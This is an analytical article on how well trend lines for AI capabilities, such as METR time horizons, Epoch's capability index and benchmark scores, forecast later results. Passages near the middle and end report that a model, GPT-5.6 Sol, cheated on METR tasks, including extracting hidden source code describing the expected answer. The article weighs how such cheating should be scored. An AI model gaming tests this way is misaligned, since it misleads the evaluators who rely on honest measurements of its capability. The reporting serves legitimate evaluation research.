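Pimpale and colleagues ran a second backtest on only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or, for compute, no model with less compute) had outscored. They forecast benchmark scores either directly or in two steps, first predicting PC-1 or Elo and then predicting the benchmark score from that.

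| Route to the forecast | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date now gives the lowest errors on both two-step routes. The test no longer includes the small models that made release date look like a poor predictor. A frontier model's release date reflects both the growth of compute and improvements in training methods, while a curve based on compute alone misses the improvements in methods. This fits what happened to the MATH boundary, but the evidence is limited because few models were ever at the frontier, some test windows lasted only two months, and the direct forecasts were about equally accurate whether they started from release date or compute.

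### Dated forecasts for early 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well AI agents would score on three benchmarks in January 2026. They predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. An agent is a language model that works through a task using tools such as a command line. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix 500 real software bugs, Cybench consists of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench measures machine learning research engineering.

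They made two kinds of forecast. The "low-elicitation" forecast assumed a simple setup with a few basic tools and no special prompts to improve performance. The "high-elicitation" forecast was for the best publicly reported results. The outcomes below are the closest available matches.

| Benchmark | Setup | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Best public result | 87% | 80.9% | +6 points |
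| SWE-bench Verified | Simple setup | 54% | 77.8% | −24 points |
| Cybench | Best public result | 66% | About 83% (estimate) | About −17 points |

The best public result on SWE-bench Verified was slightly lower than the forecast. *SWE-bench Verified*, a list from There's AI For That of scores mostly reported by developers, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% in November 2025 and no higher score until April 2026. Human forecasters in a survey were also too optimistic, expecting 88% by the end of 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

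Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best result would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In April 2026, Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not yet generally available, at 93.9%. The forecast date was off by about a month, even though the forecast score for January had been 6 points too high. Some of that accuracy was probably luck, because the interval was almost two years wide.

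The Cybench outcome is less certain because the figure of about 83% is a community estimate (82.6%) of the best score by the end of 2025, from nine people on Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*. The direction of the error is more certain, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found faster progress than expected, with the median survey forecast 20 points too low. Epoch AI found that the survey's RE-Bench forecast was about right, but that doesn't show whether Pimpale and colleagues' own forecast of 0.73 (where 1 is the level of a human expert) was accurate.

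#### Why the simple setup did so much better than forecast

The forecast for the simple setup had the largest error, 24 points. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists a score of 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026 with mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as a simple agent loop with no special tools. mini-SWE-agent isn't identical to Pimpale and colleagues' setup, which stopped after 50 messages, so part of the error may come from the software around the model.

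The difference is too large and too persistent for that to be the whole explanation. The forecast was that the simple setup would reach 90% in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) showed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months earlier.

In the data behind the forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple setup and 62% with the best public one. The forecasts for January 2026 assumed a similar gap, with 54% for the simple setup and 87% for the best. But Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the simple setup, close to the 80.9% its developer reported.

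Developers had probably trained the newer models to do much of what once required elaborate setups, such as planning a repair, running tests and trying again. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because they had fitted them almost entirely to models from before this kind of training and long reasoning became common. A model's Elo rating reflects how much people like its answers in conversation, so it doesn't necessarily rise in step with the model's skill at fixing software. So the frozen curve from Elo to benchmark score, like the MATH boundary, was too low because new training methods had raised the score at a given value of the predictor.

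## How well have AI capability trend lines predicted later results?

AI models released since early 2025 have mostly outperformed the trend lines researchers had fitted by then. METR's trend line, which has the time horizon doubling every 207 days, was too low by a factor of about two after five months and about four after a year. A rival curve in which growth levels off has been no more accurate.

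### How the error grows with lag

A trend line can miss for two reasons even if the underlying trend never changes: chance events after the cutoff, and a slope estimated from too few observations. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work out how large both errors should be. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by a constant drift μ plus a random shock n with standard deviation σ:

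y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t+1)

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, μ̂, and extends it from the latest value. The forecast for τ years ahead is then y(t) + μ̂τ, and its error is

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

An average of m changes has a variance of σ²/m, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies that variance by τ². The next τ shocks have a combined variance of τσ². They are independent of the earlier shocks that affected the estimate, so the two variances add up:

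error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

At short lags most of the error comes from new shocks. Once τ exceeds m, most of it comes from the badly estimated slope.

Now suppose the slope changes by δ just after the cutoff. The forecast falls behind by δ every year, which adds a bias of δτ:

mean squared error = σ²(τ + τ²/m) + δ²τ²

In a made-up example, a capability has yearly shocks of half a doubling and the forecaster has six years of data. The typical error is 0.5 doublings after one year and 1.3 after four. If the slope also rises once, by one doubling per year, at the start of the forecast, the typical error is 1.1 doublings after one year and 4.2 after four. More years of data would reduce the error in estimating the original slope (the τ²/m term) but not the bias caused by the change in slope.

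Farmer and Lafond tested the version without a slope change on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and milk. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using only the five latest yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with lag as the formula predicts but were about twice the predicted size, because unusually fast or slow years tended to come in runs. Using up to 16 years of history reduced the errors about as much as expected if each technology's drift is constant.

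That is good evidence for trend lines in general, but the selection of technologies probably makes them look more accurate than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the whole record wasn't statistically significant. Someone forecasting from the middle of the record couldn't have known which trends would last.

Published intervals for AI trends often leave out the δτ term. Kwa and colleagues estimated an interval for when AI will reach a month-long time horizon by varying the tasks, runs, models and fitting choices. They note that this interval doesn't allow for future changes in the trend, and that most of their uncertainty comes from those possible changes and from doubts about how well the tasks represent real work.

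### A backtest of METR's line

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes. If we start there and use the 207-day doubling time, the forecast is

horizon = 60 minutes × 2^(days since release / 207)

GPT-5 came out 164 days later and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, so the forecasts are 104 minutes for GPT-5 and 150 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In its January update of the series, METR (2026) measured 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

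The table adds three later models. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last two come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Brackets show confidence intervals.

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast | Measured | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 104 minutes | 214 minutes (117–480) | 2.1 |
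| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 150 minutes | 320 minutes (170–729) | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours (5–66) | 3.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13 | 4 hours | At least 16 hours | At least 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 5.1 hours | 11.3 to over 270 hours | 2.2 to over 50 |

The 207-day doubling time uses some data from after February 2025, because the current version of Kwa and colleagues' paper includes o3, which came out that April. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the original version's doubling time as 212 days. Using that figure changes the predictions for the first two models only slightly, to 103 and 146 minutes.

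The intervals are wide, especially at the top. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left METR with too few failures to estimate how long a task would have to be for the model to fail. But the lower ends of all three intervals are above the forecast, which is enough to show that the forecast was too low.

The starting value is uncertain too, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. If it were 106 minutes, the forecast for Opus 4.5 would be 264 minutes. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors for different models are highly correlated, because a suite with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon. The ratio between two models' horizons is therefore more certain than either horizon.

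The last row is weak evidence. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Depending on how METR treats these attempts, the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, about four and a half doublings, and METR doesn't consider any of the values reliable.

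#### One anchor and a later suite

The forecast depends on which model we start from, and METR measured the 2025 models on two versions of its task suite. This table shows the results for all four combinations of starting model and suite version, with the forecast first and the measured value second, in minutes.

| Starting model | Task suite | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 97 / 138 | 140 / 289 |
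| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | January 2026 | 104 / 214 | 150 / 320 |
| o3 | Original | 137 / 138 | 198 / 289 |
| o3 | January 2026 | 177 / 214 | 254 / 320 |

Someone who started from o3 and used the original suite would have forecast GPT-5's horizon almost exactly. Every version of the forecast for Opus 4.5 was too low, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. But o3 was already well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), so a forecast that starts from it includes some of the faster progress.

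METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting in March 2026, after publishing the January values. Even if the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by as much as a fifth, the horizon would still be 256 minutes, well above the 150 minutes forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

#### Is a miss of two doublings unusual?

Farmer and Lafond's data suggest that an error of a factor of four, or two doublings, would be unremarkable after one year for a trend as fast as METR's. Technologies in their data that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks. Their fitted relation between the two gives a shock of about 1.4 doublings a year at METR's rate of improvement. With six years of data, the typical error after one year would be about 1.5 doublings.

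This is a rough guide at best, because time horizons aren't costs, and even the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved by only about 1.2 doublings a year, compared with 1.8 for METR's line. The earlier AI models also lie close to that line, which suggests smaller shocks. But a few models released over little more than a year are too few to fully distinguish a steeper slope from a run of good luck.

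### Three doubling times from one series

METR's January update reports doubling times for three periods. The last column of the table shows when the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours), starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon of one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
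| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

All three rates fit part of the same series. The first averages slow early growth with faster growth since, so it is too low if the slope has really changed. The third relies on few models and shifts more when METR changes its tasks. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

Kwa and colleagues had already noticed the faster recent growth. They found a doubling time of 143 days among models from 2024, but had little confidence in this trend because it was based on only seven frontier models. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this rate gives 133 minutes for GPT-5 and 225 for Opus 4.5. Both forecasts are also too low, but closer than those from the long-run rate.

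The models released in 2026 provide a first test of the January rates. Starting from Opus 4.5, doubling times of 89, 131 and 197 days give time horizons of about 9, 8 and 7 hours for Opus 4.6. All three fall within the measured interval of 5 to 66 hours, so this result can't show which rate is most accurate. For Mythos Preview, the same rates give about 15, 11 and 9 hours. The measured estimate of at least 16 hours favours the fastest rate, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. Values above 16 hours are also unreliable, according to METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

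Some people still use the long-run rate for distant forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and projects that AI will then be about 200 times as capable as GPT-5, measured by the length of tasks it completes 80% of the time. Over the same period, a 131-day doubling time would give a factor of about 5,600, and an 89-day doubling time about 340,000. The 2030 value is therefore highly sensitive to the assumed doubling time, though the last figure is hard to take seriously as a forecast.

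On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful.

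Growth is exponential whether the doubling time is 207 days or 89, so continued exponential growth doesn't show that the 207-day trend line was accurate. The line covered only tasks that a program can score, so the weak results on judgment are evidence against using it to forecast AI's ability to do research in general, but not against the line itself.

### Epoch's capability index and the break in April 2024

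A second series points to a change of slope in 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

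A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models can therefore be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, provided that other models' scores connect those benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

Ho and colleagues then fitted two straight lines to the best models' capability scores, letting the data determine where the lines meet. They meet in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, almost twice as fast.

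Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, has a capability of 1.67. Someone extending the earlier slope of 0.352 a year from that point would have predicted 2.17 for August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached 2.65. The shortfall of 0.48 is more than half the distance between GPT-4o (1.77) and GPT-5. In Ho and colleagues' conversion to METR's measure, it corresponds to a time horizon about six times as long as the forecast implied.

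This backtest isn't fully fair because all the capability values come from a fit that includes 2025 data, and the early slope depends on a break that nobody could have located in April 2024. Ho and colleagues ran their own test with a cutoff at the start of September 2024, and their line only slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose the date to be as unfavourable as possible, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Every model that later raised the frontier was a reasoning model.

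#### How certain is the break?

When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it detected an acceleration that wasn't there 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. The acceleration they found in the real data, 1.95 times, also fell just short of the factor of two they had set as the threshold for a detection.

The agreement with METR's series is better evidence. Kwa and colleagues' data also suggest an acceleration in 2024, from a doubling time of about seven months to about four. The two series share many AI models, so they aren't independent, but they mostly use different tasks.

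The cause of the break is less clear than its timing. Reasoning models are the usual explanation, but the estimated break comes about five months before o1-preview was released. Either something else had already sped up progress, or the break came later than estimated. An error of a few months would be unsurprising, because there were so few frontier models in 2024.

#### A forecast for October 2028

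Ho and colleagues also estimated that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year over the whole period (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They forecast that it will reach about 4.4 in October 2028 if that rate continues, which others can check against later results.

The average rate combines the slower years before the break with the faster ones after it. Extrapolating from GPT-5 gives about 4.8 with the later slope and 3.8 with the earlier one. If the break is real and the faster growth lasts, the published forecast will be too low, as METR's long-run line was.

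Ho and colleagues convert the forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability score of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Neither figure matches the 17 weeks, so the capability score is a better basis for grading the forecast.

### Exponential or sigmoid?

All the lines so far assume that growth continues at a constant rate. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a slowdown just as well. They use METR's original measurements for 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fit a sigmoid with a ceiling γ:

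horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(a + b × date)))

Ge and colleagues place this curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper. Their curve fits the measured horizons with a root mean squared error of about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

That comparison strongly favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR's line minimises squared errors in the logarithm of minutes. Predicting 10 minutes for a model that manages 5 is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 25 to the sum of squared errors in minutes. Predicting 150 minutes for a model that manages 173 is only 13% too low but adds 529. The sigmoid therefore fits the latest few models closely, with little penalty for missing the earlier ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison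 isn't fair and that all their tests use the same data as the fits.

#### Why early data can't settle it

Far below its ceiling, a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential:

horizon ≈ γe^a × e^(b × date)

Only the product γe^a affects the curve at this stage, so doubling the ceiling γ and halving e^a gives nearly the same values. Small differences in the data therefore produce very different ceilings, which METR gives as a reason for not fitting such curves.

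At any point, the sigmoid is below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% lower, a gap too small to detect when the measured horizons are uncertain by a factor of two. It falls to half the exponential only at half the ceiling, when the slowdown is well under way. A good fit to an exponential today is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay exponential next year.

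#### Testing the slowdown on later models

METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The sigmoid must therefore pass through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in June. Because a sigmoid's inflection point is at half its ceiling, the curve must level off at roughly 200 minutes.

Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data. Its horizon on the same task suite was 289 minutes, above the 200-minute ceiling, though its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes includes 200. Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the ceiling, because its interval starts at 300 minutes. Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours, almost five times the ceiling. METR had changed its suite by then, but the change raised Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11% and GPT-5's by 55%.

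The simple sigmoid therefore failed within months. Ge and colleagues say they meant it to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not as a rigorous forecast. The later data support their claim of fragility, but in an unexpected way, since the exponential forecast also missed in the same direction as the sigmoid.

Their second model is more interesting because it includes a reason for the slowdown. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. In the fit, base ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The product can keep growing quickly if a new technology starts improving quickly whenever an old one levels off, so the forecast depends on whether another advance as useful as reasoning arrives.

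*Think Fast* (2026) measures something close to base ability. It finds that the time horizon of models answering without written reasoning has doubled every 373 days, compared with every 182 days for METR's agents. This fits the idea that reasoning accounts for much of the recent growth, although the two studies use different tasks. A single rate for the whole period can't show whether base ability has levelled off.

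The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Mythos Preview came out before the two separate, so the model shares the exponential's error for it. Testing the predicted plateau requires data from after July. The November update is the first such evidence, and it reports exponential growth on some capabilities. That is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for tasks with answers that a program can check.

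### Forecasts made by people

Human forecasters have erred in both directions, with survey forecasts too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench. The AI Futures Project has graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* and found that events moved more slowly than predicted. A forecast that assumes a large enough acceleration can therefore be too fast even in a period when METR's long-run trend line was too slow.

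Most longer forecasts have no outcome to compare with yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check its calibration. We can still see how the forecasts have changed. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and their median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026, according to O'Neill and colleagues.

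Forecasters who use all the available information should be about as likely to be surprised by fast progress as by slow progress. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that they underestimated the pace of progress or were slow to take in news of it. However, a single large surprise that affected everyone at once could also produce such a run. The methods are less independent than they look, because forecasters read the same results and each other's forecasts.

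The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably automate all labour, yet the median dates for the two are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues also report that different framings of the same definition can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, as much as the whole revision for the first question. A change in the median is therefore informative only if the survey asked the same question in the same way each time.

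## What happens to a forecast when the benchmark changes?

In January 2026, METR ran some older AI models on a revised set of tasks. The models had not changed, but GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. A trend line fitted to the old values now had the wrong starting point and slope, for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

A trend line forecasts results on a particular test, so an apparent structural break can come from the test instead of the AI models.

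### Level, slope and spread

If a change to the test multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. If it raises newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', the doubling time gets shorter. Changes that affect models irregularly add scatter to the results, which makes the doubling time harder to estimate.

| Change | Main effect on the series |
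|---|---|
| New tasks | Level, and also slope if they suit strong models more than weak ones |
| Corrected answers | Level, mostly for models close to a perfect score |
| Different agent software | Spread, because some models gain and others lose |
| Larger inference budget | Level, and also slope if newer models make better use of it |
| New scoring rule | Slope, if the rule matters more for newer models |
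| Score ceiling | Slope for percentage scores, spread for time horizons |

An inference budget is the amount of computing a model may use while it works on a task. A fixed budget can make some systems look weaker than they are and change their ranking, according to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint that audits public data on AI progress. Suppose a tenfold larger budget doubled the horizon of a 2026 model and did nothing for a 2024 model. With the larger budget, measured growth over those two years would include one extra doubling.

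### METR's new tasks and software

The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest.

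The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131, because older models' horizons went down and newer models' went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. Its long-run trend combines their old values with the other models' new ones, without adjustment. If the new suite would have lowered these three models' horizons as it lowered GPT-4's, the doubling time should be shorter than 196 days.

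METR also switched from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, the switch lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model's results vary from run to run. Horizons did not consistently rise or fall across five models, so the new software mainly added variation to the estimates.

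### Errors in the human times

A time horizon also depends on METR's estimate of how long each task takes a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, as we would expect if the human times are all wrong by a similar factor. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the slope of the trend.

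Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The best models crossed that easy range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the scale. The scale doesn't explain the forecast errors since then, because the later models' horizons were all well above 30 minutes.

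### Linking two versions through shared systems

To convert results from an old test to a new one, researchers run the same AI systems on both. These shared systems are called anchors. For time horizons, the simplest link is a straight line in logarithms:

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If b is 1, every horizon on the new test is the same multiple of the horizon on the old one, so the doubling time stays the same. Otherwise, one doubling on the old test corresponds to b doublings on the new one, so we divide the old doubling time by b to get the new one.

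Costa fitted this line to seven AI models with horizons on both METR suites and got a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). The table shows the result of applying this slope to the long-run doubling time of 207 days.

| Link slope b | Doubling time on the new suite | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no stretching) | 207 days | 39 times |
| 1.021 (low end) | 203 days | 42 times |
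| 1.206 (estimate) | 172 days | 83 times |
| 1.390 (high end) | 149 days | 163 times |

The change of suite therefore explains part of the error in METR's old trend line. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the old doubling time of 207 days predicts a horizon of 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The linked doubling time of 172 days predicts 4 hours, a third of the measured 12. At the high end of the link's interval, the forecast is 5 hours, at the bottom of the range METR considers plausible for that model.

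Seven anchors are too few for a precise link. Costa calculates that a test with so few systems would have 80% power only if the slope differed from 1 by at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems with similar noise and a similar range of scores. His method also treats the old horizons as exact, although their intervals often span a factor of four or more.

The estimate also depends heavily on two versions of GPT-4, which have by far the shortest horizons. Fitting the same line to the seven models in METR's January table gives a slope of 1.26, but fitting only the five models from 2025 gives 1.03. Five points are too few to rule out a slope of 1.2. Still, someone forecasting from a 2025 model might do just as well by raising every old value by about a quarter and leaving the doubling time unchanged. When Costa drops one system at a time, the slope stays between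 1.13 and 1.28, but at least one version of GPT-4 always remains in the fit.

#### Linking percentage scores

When scores are percentages, whether a new benchmark seems to spread models further apart can depend on the scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating MMLU-Pro scores to MMLU scores was 1.31 in raw percentages, 1.98 in logarithms of the percentages and 0.98 in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The gaps between models therefore look about a third larger on MMLU-Pro in raw percentages, but almost unchanged in log-odds.

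The Epoch index uses the same principle for dozens of benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, to have enough anchors. The scores alone don't determine the units, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every benchmark's slope gives the same predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The link is weakest for new benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to zero, and they think they probably overestimated how hard those are.

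### How few systems connect the records

Costa's audit covers 62 AI systems, with data up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

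This makes it very hard to forecast time horizons from compute. The seven systems come from companies and years with available compute figures, so they may not be typical of the rest.

The overlap might have been a little larger if Costa had also counted METR's original suite, for which METR lists 2025 measurements of several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B. But using these measurements would mean relying on the uncertain link between the two suites.

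Costa also finds that 52 of the 71 quantitative events in his record (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. This probably overstates the imbalance, because the 52 could be 26 systems counted twice, once for the horizon at 50% success and once for the horizon at 80%. Counting each system once would give 26 of 45 (58%). Costa chose the systems for this analysis, so neither percentage describes AI evaluation in general. But a flaw shared by METR's tasks would affect all of these results, and no other programme has measured the same thing for long enough to reveal it.

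### The correction of March 2026

METR fits a curve to each AI model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting program also penalised large values of k, which made every curve too shallow. METR (2026) explains that this mistake tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong models, making the trend too steep.

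Most of the suite's tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the estimate of where its success rate falls to 50% depends on extending the curve to longer tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If the curve's steepness, k, is 1, it reaches 50% at 8 hours, but if k is 0.8, it reaches 50% at 11.3 hours.

The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, and even that figure is sensitive to choices that look minor. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, which could only improve the model's record, its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours. This happened because removing a few failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful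 of them.

These problems are worst at the top of the scale. None of the tasks takes people longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated in its February progress report, and in May it added its warning about values above 16 hours. A time horizon has no fixed maximum, so the estimate becomes extremely uncertain, rather than leveling off, when a model runs out of hard tasks.

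### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, the treatment of cheating mattered more than any of these choices. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon under three rules for handling it. The last column shows the doubling time each rule would imply, measured from Opus 4.6, which came out about 140 days earlier and had a horizon of 12 hours.

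| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No growth |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 55 days |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | Under 32 days |

None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can set the horizon too low. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer key.

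METR set all three figures aside and judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be a sensible judgement about risk, but we can't use it to check the trend, because METR relied on the trend to reach it.

If AI models cheat more as they improve, the scoring rule will affect the slope of the series, not just one point. Forecasters of time horizons therefore need to state, before the results come in, how they will treat cheating.

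### Why a series near its ceiling looks like a slowdown

Percentage scores can't exceed 100%, so they must level off even if ability keeps growing. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit every year and its score follows the sigmoid 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is ability minus the test's difficulty. The last column shows what happens if 4% of the questions are faulty and nobody can get them right.

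| Year | x | Score | Score with 4% faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 48% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 70% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 85% |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 94% |

The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3 even though ability growth doesn't slow. Converting the scores to log-odds recovers x exactly in the third column, but in the fourth it gives a final-year gain of 0.4 units instead of 1. Small errors in the score also matter much more near the top, because one percentage point corresponds to 0.04 units of ability at a score of 50% and about 0.22 units at 95%.

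Many benchmarks may already be in this range. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and defined saturation as the point where the best models approach the ceiling and their scores are too close to tell apart. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error (SE):

index = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²)

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. The share rose from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only four benchmarks had private questions.

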